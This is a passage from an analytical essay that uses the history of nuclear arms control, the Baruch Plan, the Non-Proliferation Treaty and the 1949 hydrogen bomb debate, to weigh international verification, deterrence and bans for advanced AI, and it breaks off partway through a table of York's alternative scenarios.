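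Others therefore blame Stalin, who had committed fully to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima. But by mid-1946 the Americans were also negotiating mainly for propaganda.

Inspection also posed a problem that goodwill alone couldn't have solved. To rule out a secret bomb programme, inspectors would have had to travel all over the Soviet Union, and what they learned would have shown American bombers where to strike. Less intrusive inspections would have left the Americans exposed to a surprise. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to produce the failure. They seem right, although they concede that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American one.

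Zaidi and Dafoe draw several lessons for people who want to control other dangerous technologies. The most encouraging is that an extreme idea can quickly become official policy after a shock. Baruch gave his speech only ten months after Hiroshima. But much of the support for international control was shallow. Politicians backed it because it was popular, and dropped it when a Soviet spy ring came to light in early 1946 and relations worsened. By 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe also stress that secrecy gave Groves great power over policy, because he could dismiss opponents as ignorant of facts he wouldn't show them.

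*The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), by staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, pointed out that once countries have made bomb material, each can declare most of it and hide the rest. The more they make, the harder it is to rule out a hidden stock. The paper suggested that a weapon nobody had built yet might be easier to control. In 1949 Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi had proposed a mutual pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1952 some advisers wanted to postpone its first test for similar reasons.

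### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty did differently

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded mainly because its aims were much narrower than those of earlier plans for international control. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them, while the other members promised not to build any and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate because neither had to disarm first and neither wanted more nuclear powers. Many of the countries that agreed not to build weapons also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

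The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. It checks plants that countries own and run themselves, an arrangement Lilienthal's consultants had thought inadequate. The 2026 forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes the agency's work as "partial measures". These have worked fairly well with governments that mostly intended to comply. They didn't stop North Korea, which joined the treaty, later left and built nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. The treaty also did little to restrain the two largest arsenals.

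### Counting chips instead of uranium

For AI, the closest equivalent to the uranium that the Atomic Development Authority would have owned is compute.

| | Fissile material | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Uranium mines and very large plants | A few chip makers, mostly in Taiwan for the most advanced chips |
| Detection | Gives off radiation | Gives off none, but large data centres are hard to hide |
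| Civilian uses | Mainly power stations and research | Almost every industry |
| Useful life | Thousands of years | A few years before better chips replace it |
| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum | Falls as training methods improve |
| Product | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy the model |

Some of these differences help inspectors. A government that hid plutonium in 1950 would still have usable plutonium today, whereas hidden chips soon fall behind newer ones. The differences in the last two rows cause inspectors the most trouble. A compute limit that covers every dangerous training run this year may miss some next year, and inspectors who count chips can't recover a stolen model.

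*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was an early attempt to learn from nuclear inspection. Baker expected AI inspections to face many of the same difficulties, such as protecting secrets, restricting companies as well as governments, and counting equipment with both civilian and military uses. He thought governments would be less willing to accept costly inspections for AI because AI security was a low priority, but that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

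*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors account for compute, using six layers of verification. They could try to account for electricity or algorithms instead, but compute requires less intrusion. A country or company would show that it had used all its large-scale compute for permitted purposes. If every claim in the framework holds, no large-scale compute was left over for a forbidden training run, but a single large undeclared data centre would undermine that conclusion.

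Inspectors also need to know how large a violation must be to matter. A scientific paper submitted to the UN commission in 1946 set that threshold at one secret bomb a year, or five in total. AI has no such unit, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of compute in a training run as a stand-in for danger. The paper says that an international body would ideally approve the evidence that each model is safe, but that AI safety is too poorly understood for this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly says that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, whereas researchers who study the inner workings of AI models can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

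The Acheson-Lilienthal mechanism therefore transfers to AI only in part. Monitoring compute could give early warning of a very large training run, as monitoring uranium mines could of a bomb, but not of smaller runs, distillation or stolen weights. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have been easier in 1946 if the two powers had been roughly equal, because they could have made matching concessions. American and Chinese AI developers are much closer to each other than the two nuclear programmes were then, so the political conditions are better in this respect. Neither country has a superintelligence to surrender, so they could still agree to the sort of advance limit that McMahon's staff had in mind. But a proposal that began with a survey of Chinese data centres would repeat Baruch's mistake.

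An American monopoly is the alternative to an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that the United States might not need an agreement if strict chip export controls and very strong security for model weights preserved its lead. Groves hoped that controlling uranium would do the same. Chip controls may well slow a rival, but Chinese developers are only months behind, so a government that relied on the controls to delay them by twenty years would repeat his error.

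### An atomic energy agency for AI

Academics, technology executives and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have all compared AI with nuclear energy, and in 2023 Guterres backed the idea of an AI watchdog modelled on the IAEA. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that the model fits badly because nuclear energy is a well-defined set of techniques that depend on specific materials found in only some places. It adds that companies build frontier AI, and international organisations tend to resist giving companies a direct role.

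People who propose such an agency may have different institutions in mind. The IAEA inspects facilities that others own. A group of researchers in Hatz's review instead revives the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. International ownership would solve a problem that inspectors can't, that of judging what a frontier model is for, because any company or country training one outside the joint project would be breaking the rules. But it would require governments to take over some of the most valuable companies in the world. In 1946 the American government already owned its bomb plants, and it still wasn't willing to give them up first.

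An IAEA-style agency is more realistic, though the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be hard to copy. A country that gave up building frontier models would also depend on the countries still building them for the civilian benefits, and would want guaranteed access in return.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which he directs, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the leading powers can restrain each other without an agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Like Katzke and Futerman, they fear that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it.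 They expect the threatened country to disable the rival's project with covert sabotage, a cyberattack or, if necessary, bombs. Since every government can foresee this, they think none will try to build superintelligence.

To deter dangerous AI projects, each side has to notice them in time and be able to stop them, and its rival has to believe that it would. Both sides also have to agree roughly on which projects count as dangerous. Large data centres are easier to find than the Soviet bomb plants were, but a forbidden project would be hard to tell from ordinary commercial work.

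The comparison with mutual assured destruction is misleading because under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to attack first to stop a rival from building advanced AI. MAIM is closer to the preventive war that LeMay and others wanted in the 1940s. The United States rejected that war partly because it couldn't find its targets and expected the Soviets to invade Europe in return. Cyberattacks make a first strike easier to carry out and to deny, so a government might be more tempted to try one.

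Hiding missiles in submarines made nuclear deterrence more stable, because neither side could hope to disarm the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that protecting AI projects could make deterrence dangerously unstable, because if the projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only threat left. Companies already have good reasons to protect their data centres from hackers and thieves. The paper also objects that any attack could escalate into a wider war.

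Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a good case that a national project to build superintelligence would alarm other powers, but a much weaker case that this alarm would keep the peace. MAIM could also hinder an agreement. Inspectors verifying an agreement would need to know where the large data centres are, and a government planning sabotage would want the same information. Stalin had a similar reason to keep nuclear inspectors out of the Soviet Union.

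### Diplomacy in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine countries, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The signatories agreed to develop common methods for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training.

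The Dutch text lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text omits the word. Neither provides for inspectors. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

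Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested they start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries also need common methods to verify risks.

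In 1946 the United States, which led in nuclear technology, grudgingly proposed a plan for controlling it. On AI, it has preferred self-regulation. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in September President Trump had technology executives sign an agreement based mainly on that principle.

One idea from the Barbados summit resembles the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries got help with nuclear power in exchange for accepting inspectors. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Unlike the treaty, the proposal doesn't require inspections in return.

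## The 1949 proposal to renounce the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American scientists and officials decided that the right response was an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or Super. On 21 October the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked its General Advisory Committee (GAC) for advice. According to Galison and Bernstein, the AEC asked whether the United States would actually use a Super, and whether one would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs. It also asked how many scientists and plants and how much money the work would require. A reactor could use its spare neutrons to make either plutonium for fission bombs or tritium for Supers, so making more tritium meant making less plutonium.

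Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The ninth, Seaborg, was in Sweden. The AEC's official history, in the Department of Energy's *Research*, records that Carroll Wilson, the commission's general manager, doubted that the committee could reach any conclusions in a long weekend. He suggested a panel that would study the matter for several weeks. The committee finished its report that Sunday afternoon.

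### What the committee recommended

The General Advisory Committee (1949) supported further work on fission weapons. It wanted the AEC to study ways of making more uranium-235 and plutonium, put more effort into battlefield atomic weapons, and start on a reactor that would supply large numbers of neutrons. It also strongly favoured the booster, a fission bomb containing a little deuterium and tritium to strengthen the explosion.

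The members thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. Only a test explosion could settle whether a design would work. Only the means of delivery would limit the power of a working Super. Aircraft could carry only so much, but a ship could carry a bomb of almost any size.

The committee was considering a weapon that released 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and destroyed 20 to 100 times the area. The area destroyed grows only as the two-thirds power of the energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys 100 times the area. The members therefore weren't sure that a Super would destroy a square mile more cheaply than fission bombs. A smaller Super would have no advantage.

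All eight opposed an all-out effort then and hoped the country could avoid developing the weapon altogether. They also wanted the government to release enough information for a public statement of policy. They disagreed about whether an American commitment to renounce it should depend on the Soviet Union.

### The two cases for renunciation

Conant, Oppenheimer and four others proposed unilateral restraint: the United States should give up the Super whatever the Soviet Union did. The other four were Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, and two engineers and managers from industry, Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley. Their argument, in an annex to the report, runs roughly as follows:

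1. A Super has no limit to its power, and its purpose is to devastate a vast area with one bomb. Using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, so it might become "a weapon of genocide".
2. The radioactivity from even a few very large Supers might do harm around the world.
3. Reasonable people everywhere would see the weapon as an intolerable threat to humanity, so owning it would hurt the United States.
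4. An American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from having one.
5. If the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.
6. The United States could therefore do without the Super, and by doing so it could set an example of limits on war.

The security argument depends on the fifth step. Oppenheimer went further at lunch that Saturday, telling the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez that the Soviet Union would build a Super if the United States did, but not otherwise. The annex's argument doesn't depend on that claim. If atomic bombs are an adequate answer to a Soviet Super, the United States can safely forgo the Super even if the Soviet Union builds one.

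In December DuBridge estimated that about thirty atomic bombs could do as much damage as one Super to any realistic target. Each Super would use the fissile material of four atomic bombs, and the reactor time needed for its tritium could produce material for another four. With some allowance for other resources, he concluded that Supers would destroy only two or three times as much area as the atomic bombs that could be made in their place. That advantage is real but would hardly decide a war.

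Fermi and Rabi signed a separate, more harshly worded annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to tell the world that starting to develop it would be wrong on fundamental ethical principles, and at the same time to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one.

The pledge would not require inspections, a demand that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Nobody could rely on a Super without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that existing instruments could detect another power's test, as American aircraft had detected the Soviet atomic test that September. But a government could claim to keep the pledge while working on the bomb in secret until its first test. Fermi and Rabi relied on the American atomic stockpile to cover that risk.

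The committee's main report says that some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response, and the AEC described their view to Truman the same way. But Fermi and Rabi's annex doesn't explain what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused. If developing the weapon is wrong on fundamental principles, a Soviet refusal doesn't make it right. Fermi and Rabi also wrote that atomic bombs provided adequate retaliation for the "production or use" of a Super, so a refusal wouldn't make an American Super necessary either. Galison and Bernstein point out that the two groups never debated this with each other.

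Two explanations could fill the gap. The condition may have been a bargaining position, since a country that has already promised to hold back has nothing left to offer in a negotiation. Or atomic bombs might deter an attack but not threats. Bethe gave the second reason in February 1950, when he told a television audience that the only case for an American Super was that the Soviet Union might get one first and demand surrender. Fermi and Rabi made neither argument, but the bargaining explanation fits better with what they wrote because it is consistent with their claim that atomic bombs were enough.

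### The case for building it

On 5 October, Strauss, then an AEC commissioner, made the first formal proposal for an all-out effort in a memorandum to his colleagues. He called for a "quantum jump", with money and talent committed on the scale of the Manhattan Project if necessary. He also mentioned the Super to Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who found that Truman seemed never to have heard of it. Truman wanted Strauss to force the issue up to the White House quickly.

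Lawrence and Alvarez reached the same conclusion separately at Berkeley. They reasoned that the Soviet Union would have great difficulty matching American production of atomic bombs, so it had every incentive to take a short cut to the Super, and that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa was one of the world's leading experts on the light elements. They had no sign of a Soviet programme. On 7 October they visited Los Alamos, where nobody yet knew how to make the weapon work. Teller told them they could help in the meantime by persuading the AEC to build a reactor that could make tritium. Three days later, they told McMahon over lunch that for the first time they feared the United States could lose a war.

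Teller made his case in an open letter to his Los Alamos colleagues, dated 13 October. He wanted the laboratory either to develop a Super as soon as possible or to be able to say with reasonable confidence that it couldn't be done. He thought the Soviet Union was making progress at least as fast as the United States, and that the American position would be hopeless if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first. Convincing proof that the weapon was impossible would have removed the fear of a Soviet one, which the GAC's proposed renunciation would not have done.

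The commissioners split three to two, and Lilienthal sent their views to the White House on 9 November in *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth opposed developing the Super at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed. Dean thought publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

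Dean's plan is closer to Fermi and Rabi's than the vote suggests. All three would have offered the Soviet Union a deal first. But Dean wouldn't have renounced anything while he waited for an answer, and he said plainly what he would do if the Soviets refused.

On 25 November Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, set out the fullest argument from inside the commission:

1. The odds of producing a Super were better than even.
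2. The Soviet Union was capable of building one and already knew the principle. Since the work might take only about two years, a programme that had begun earlier could be well along.
3. A "government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds.
4. If the United States renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union could easily become its only owner.
5. American policy had always been to have forces as well armed as anyone else's.
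6. The president should therefore order the work at the highest priority, subject to advice from the Departments of Defense and State.

The point about atheism adds nothing, because a religious government that distrusted the United States would have had the same reasons to build. The fourth step is much stronger. Earlier that month Strauss had asked Smyth in writing whether the Soviet Union could build a Super, whether it might try, and whether the United States could then risk not having one. Smyth answered "yes" to the first two questions and "I don't know" to the third.

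They also disagreed about which mistake would be easier to correct. Smyth thought the country could reverse a decision against the Super more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss replied in effect that this didn't apply to a public promise, because the Kremlin wouldn't believe it and withdrawing it during a crisis might look like a declaration of hostile intent. Both were probably right, since Smyth was thinking about laboratory work and Strauss about a public announcement. Strauss's objection therefore counts against the speech the GAC wanted from Truman, and much less against simply waiting.

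In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, McMahon called the choice one of the gravest any president had faced. He saw no moral difference between one explosion and many smaller ones that did as much damage. A Super might burn 1,000 square miles, but so might 143 atomic bombs. By his figures, conventional raids on Hamburg had killed more people than the bomb at Hiroshima. He argued that as long as the United States offered to give up the Super under an enforceable system of control, only a country that refused the offer would be in the wrong.

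This was awkward for a committee that had just recommended making more atomic bombs. DuBridge replied that the country had no reason to make its moral position worse, even if it was already bad. The committee's report contains a better answer. An atomic bomb could be the right size for an airfield or a factory, but a Super only made sense if it was enormous, so a country that built one was planning for targets the size of cities.

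The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised on 23 November that sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "would be intolerable" and that the country had to find out whether the bomb was feasible. Their longer paper of 13 January 1950 described it as a possible deterrent, a means of retaliation and a weapon against enemy forces. They expected it to reassure allies and the American public. They put the cost of settling its feasibility at $100 million to $200 million and saw no need for a crash programme. They denied any intention of destroying large cities as such, and thought it folly to argue over whether one weapon was more immoral than another when war itself was immoral.

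The hydrogen bomb's military value remained vague. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told the GAC that it would be mainly psychological. Robert LeBaron, who led the Pentagon's liaison with the AEC, admitted that analysts had not thought deeply about how to use the weapon. The most concrete argument in its favour was that only one bomber would have to get through, and it could miss by miles. But Paul Fine, an AEC physicist, estimated that unless Supers were very large, they would destroy hardly more area than the fission bombs the country could make from the same materials. Geography also favoured the Soviet Union, because many large American cities stood on the coast, within reach of a bomb in a ship's hold, and few Soviet ones did.

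### Scientists who changed sides

Galison and Bernstein found from letters, diaries and minutes that hardly anyone held the same view of the hydrogen bomb throughout. The transcripts of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing encouraged later writers to see two fixed camps, one led by Lawrence and Teller and the other by Conant and Oppenheimer.

| | During the war | Late 1945 | 1947 to mid-1949 | October 1949 to January 1950 |
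|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, with a mutual pledge |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid it little attention | For |
| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For | For |
| Teller | For | For | For | For |

In September 1945, Compton wrote that he, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence would rather lose a war than win it through the human disaster that a Super would cause. In 1949, two of the four were campaigning for the weapon.

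Oppenheimer changed his position on the hydrogen bomb for the last time over nine days in October 1949. On 21 October he wrote to Conant that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and that they had always known someone had to do it. On 30 October he signed the annex that said no one should ever produce the weapon. He later credited the change to Conant, who had flatly refused to accept the Super, and suggested that going along with him had been a mistake. Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme on both dates. He had already complained in the letter that Congress and the military were seizing on the Super as the way to save the country, and he feared that such a commitment would be dangerous. But over those nine days he changed his view of whether the country should explore the weapon at all.

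Fermi changed his mind even faster. In 1948, when Conant objected to work on the booster as a step towards the Super, Fermi answered that it was unwise to remain ignorant of the possibilities. On Saturday 29 October 1949, he still thought the country had to explore the Super and could decide later whether to use it. Rabi agreed with him that afternoon, and had warmly welcomed Lawrence and Alvarez earlier in the month. By Sunday both Fermi and Rabi had signed the statement calling the weapon evil. After Truman's decision, Fermi went to Los Alamos to help with the calculations.

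Galison and Bernstein relate these reversals to outside events. Hiroshima turned the scientists against bigger bombs, the failure of the Baruch Plan led several of them to support such weapons again, and the Soviet test divided them. In October 1949 Bethe had nearly agreed to join Teller, but Weisskopf changed his mind in a long talk about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. Bethe started consulting on the project only after war broke out in Korea.

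But the question had also changed. Before September 1949, work on the Super had meant a few physicists doing calculations for some months, and a scientist could consistently support that while opposing a second Manhattan Project. The majority annex went much further and called for permanent renunciation, but its support was weaker than its six signatures suggest. Lilienthal thought the committee might have favoured the Super if Conant hadn't opposed it so firmly. In December Buckley, who had signed, wrote that he still opposed an all-out effort but didn't want the United States to publicly renounce research. He favoured a careful study, which was close to what the Joint Chiefs were requesting by January.

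The committee lost some authority because its members had changed their minds. LeBaron couldn't understand why they objected to speeding up a programme they had approved for years, and Strauss's letter to Truman quoted Oppenheimer and Fermi's 1945 endorsement. Neither point is evidence against the argument that atomic bombs were enough.

### How Truman decided

The debate was secret until November, when the Washington Post reported that Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had mentioned the Super on television. Truman forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss it publicly and gave the question to three men: Lilienthal, who opposed the weapon, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who wanted it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whose view would decide the matter. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and couldn't see how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

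Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met once in December and not again until 31 January, partly because Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other. According to Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*, Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' January paper straight to the president without going through the other two. Truman thought it "made a lot of sense". Lilienthal wanted to show it to Oppenheimer's committee, the GAC, since it was mostly a reply to their report, but Truman treated it as confidential advice, and the GAC never got to answer it.

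The opposition was also weakening. At a hearing on 27 January, Smyth and Pike would no longer commit to the position they had taken in November. Bernard Baruch and several senators had publicly endorsed the Super, and McMahon's committee was about to send Truman its own recommendation.

On the morning of 31 January the three men met with their aides. Acheson's staff had drafted an order to find out whether the Super was feasible and to defer a decision on producing it. Johnson had the deferral removed. Lilienthal argued that the government should first examine its growing dependence on weapons of mass destruction. Acheson disagreed with little of this, but thought pressure from Congress ruled out any delay. Lilienthal reluctantly joined the recommendation.

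Johnson already had an appointment with the president at half past twelve, so they used that. Truman met with Acheson, Johnson, Lilienthal, Souers and James Lay, who was about to succeed Souers. No scientist was present. Truman said that the United States should never use these weapons, but that Soviet behaviour left no choice except to make them. He cut Lilienthal short, and the meeting took about seven minutes.

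Coffey calls the decision political and thinks Truman simply needed to look tough. That better explains why Truman decided so quickly than why he chose to go ahead. His military advisers, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and probably most of Congress favoured going ahead, and Galison and Bernstein consider the outcome virtually inevitable given how much Truman respected Acheson's judgement.

Truman's formal decision was limited. In *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he directed the AEC to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, at a pace it would settle with the Department of Defense. The New York Review of Books notes that he also kept his public announcement as low-key as possible, though the *New York Times* reported in its headline that he had ordered the bomb built. The headline was closer to the truth because,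 as the GAC had explained in October, only a full test could show whether a Super would work. An order to determine feasibility was therefore an order to build at least one.

Galison and Bernstein, who worked from FBI and AEC records, conclude that Truman learned of Klaus Fuchs's confession the day after his decision of 31 January, and they found no evidence from the time that his advisers knew earlier. Coffey writes that Truman already knew when he decided, but Galison and Bernstein's account is better documented. If they are right, the spy case cannot explain the decision. It did contribute to the next one. Officials feared that Fuchs had given away the secrets of the Super, although Oppenheimer doubted that he had known any worth having. Partly because of that fear, Truman secretly ordered preparations on 10 March for producing the weapon, without waiting to learn whether it would work.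 Acheson's staff had wanted him to put off that decision.

### Forgoing one class of AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. They did not object to AI tools in general, which they thought might greatly improve health and prosperity.

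Like the GAC, they proposed to give up one class of a technology and go on developing the rest. But their terms differ from those in both 1949 annexes. The majority wanted to renounce the hydrogen bomb permanently, while Fermi and Rabi made renunciation depend on what a rival did. The newer ban would end once the two conditions were met. It would presumably bind everyone, though the short statement doesn't explain who would enforce it.

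In 1949 a hydrogen bomb could be distinguished from other bombs by whether it got most of its energy from fusion. Even so, the GAC blurred the distinction by backing the booster, which burned a little fusion fuel, and a new reactor to make tritium, which a Super would also need. The committee had to ask the AEC to make sure its contractors understood that the reactor was not a step towards a Super.

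Superintelligence has no such physical mark. AI abilities grow gradually and unevenly. A model may outdo every expert in one field and make elementary mistakes in another, so developers could argue for a long time about whether they had reached superintelligence. The tritium problem is also much worse for AI, because almost everything that improves a permitted model, including chips, data and training methods, would also help to build a forbidden one, so a country could keep its promise for years and still end up one training run away from breaking it.

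Developing a superintelligence would also be less conspicuous than testing a bomb, because the work could pass for ordinary commercial training. But just as only a test could show whether the Super would work, developers have to train a model to find out what it can do. A ban that allowed research right up to a prohibited capability would therefore risk developers reaching it by accident, so the ban would have to stop them some way below it.

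The GAC could also tell the public that the Super had no known use outside war, and the AEC told Truman the same. But people who want superintelligence expect it to cure diseases and speed up science. The signers can reply that less powerful AI would deliver most of this, much as DuBridge argued that atomic bombs were enough. DuBridge could test his claim by counting bombs and square miles, but the signers can't test theirs because nobody knows which discoveries would require a superintelligence.

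The case for restraint is stronger now in one respect. A hydrogen bomb was dangerous mainly to the people its owner aimed it at, so Strauss could reasonably think the Soviets would gain from being the only ones to have it. That reasoning fails for a superintelligence its makers can't control, because it would endanger them too. This is the danger behind Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

The 1949 proposal therefore transfers poorly to superintelligence as a whole, because it relied on a recognisable weapon and a detectable test. It transfers better to particular uses of AI. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is easy to state, and neither country had to give up medical or commercial uses of AI to make it. But neither can tell from outside whether the other has handed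 the decision to software, so the agreement lacks the check that Fermi and Rabi expected detectable tests to provide.

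## Whether the Soviet Union would have held back too

In October 1949 Oppenheimer told Alvarez that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb only if the United States did. This was a guess, and nobody can check it because the United States went ahead, but some evidence bears on it. If Soviet leaders had committed themselves to the bomb before the Americans did, American restraint could hardly have stopped them. Their private papers record some of their reasons, and people who worked for them have said how they think Stalin would have reacted to American restraint. How the Soviet Union later behaved under agreements it could have broken is weaker evidence, because Stalin was dead by then.

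Even if the Soviet Union would not have held back, that wouldn't prove that the GAC gave bad advice, because its majority had argued that the United States could forgo the Super whatever the Soviet Union did. Judging that argument requires estimating how much worse off the United States would have been if it had held back and the Soviet Union had not. That depends more on test dates and arsenals than on Stalin's intentions.

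### The Soviet programme before Truman's decision

The historian David Holloway, who interviewed several of the Soviet bomb's designers, describes the start of Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In 1946 a few Soviet scientists reported that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible, but it had to wait until they had an atomic bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an account of the American ideas, and the leadership set up two groups to look for a design, one under Yakov Zeldovich, which received the intelligence, and one under Igor Tamm, which didn't.

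Tamm's group included his former student Andrei Sakharov, who had turned down invitations to join the atomic bomb project in 1946 and 1947. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* describes how Sakharov lost faith in the first design, the Truba or "tube", which grew out of the stolen American ideas. He proposed the Sloyka, named after a layered pastry, which alternated layers of fusion fuel with heavy fissionable material.

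In the summer of 1949 the leading physicists met at the Soviet weapons laboratory and recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the bomb project, was busy with the first atomic test. The test succeeded in August, but he still hadn't acted on the recommendation when Truman's announcement appeared in the American newspapers. He then asked Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, for draft decrees at once. Stalin signed two before the end of February 1950, one for the hydrogen bomb and one for producing its lithium fuel. In his covering letter, Beria explained that the enemy would soon have a new and very powerful weapon, so the Soviet Union needed one too, though it would be difficult and expensive.

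Earlier writers didn't have these documents. York thought the two countries had started their high-priority programmes at about the same time. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the Soviet decision might even have come first. On Holloway's dates, the American announcement came first and prompted the Soviet decrees. An American action had also prompted a Soviet one in 1945. That May, Beria and Kurchatov were asking for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the project into a crash programme.

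This is good evidence that the Americans made the Soviet Union hurry, but much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders would otherwise not have built the weapon. Their physicists had recommended it before Truman's announcement, and Beria's delay after the August test lasted only about five months.

### Sakharov's verdict

Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Beria from building the hydrogen bomb. He thought that if the United States had abandoned or suspended its own work, they would have seen this as a trick or as stupidity, and continued either way.

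Sakharov was a young physicist in 1949 and took no part in Stalin's decisions. He also had a personal stake in the answer. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* notes that he remained convinced all his life that his work on the bomb had been necessary, and quotes him calling his early outlook "practically a mirror image" of Teller's. But what historians know of Stalin supports him. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Stalin's policy after Hiroshima was to get a bomb as fast as possible and meanwhile to show that nobody could intimidate him. Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr's hope that openness would lead to cooperation, but came to doubt it. The secret Soviet buildup of biological weapons after Nixon gave up the American ones also fits Sakharov's view.

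Sakharov was judging an American decision to stop alone. His verdict counts for less against a mutual test ban, of the kind Fermi and Rabi's pledge implied, because a ban would have given Stalin something in return and let each side watch the other. Bundy's main complaint is that nobody put this option to Truman. He pointed out that the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which had no inspectors either, had by then lasted almost twenty years. The biological weapons treaty failed without inspectors, but a secret laboratory is far easier to hide than an explosion in the open air. Still, the 1963 ban required much less of both countries, since they already had hydrogen bombs and could go on testing underground.

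Stalin would very probably have gone ahead with the weapon even if the United States had unilaterally renounced it. He might have considered a mutual ban, but nothing found so far in the Soviet record suggests that he would have accepted one.

### York's alternative worlds

York's argument starts from that pessimistic assumption. He had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up after Teller pressed for a second weapons laboratory. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he supposed that the United States had followed the GAC's advice in full, forgoing the Super but pushing ahead with the booster and better fission bombs, and that the Soviet Union had ignored the example. He then worked out two versions of what might have followed.

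| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
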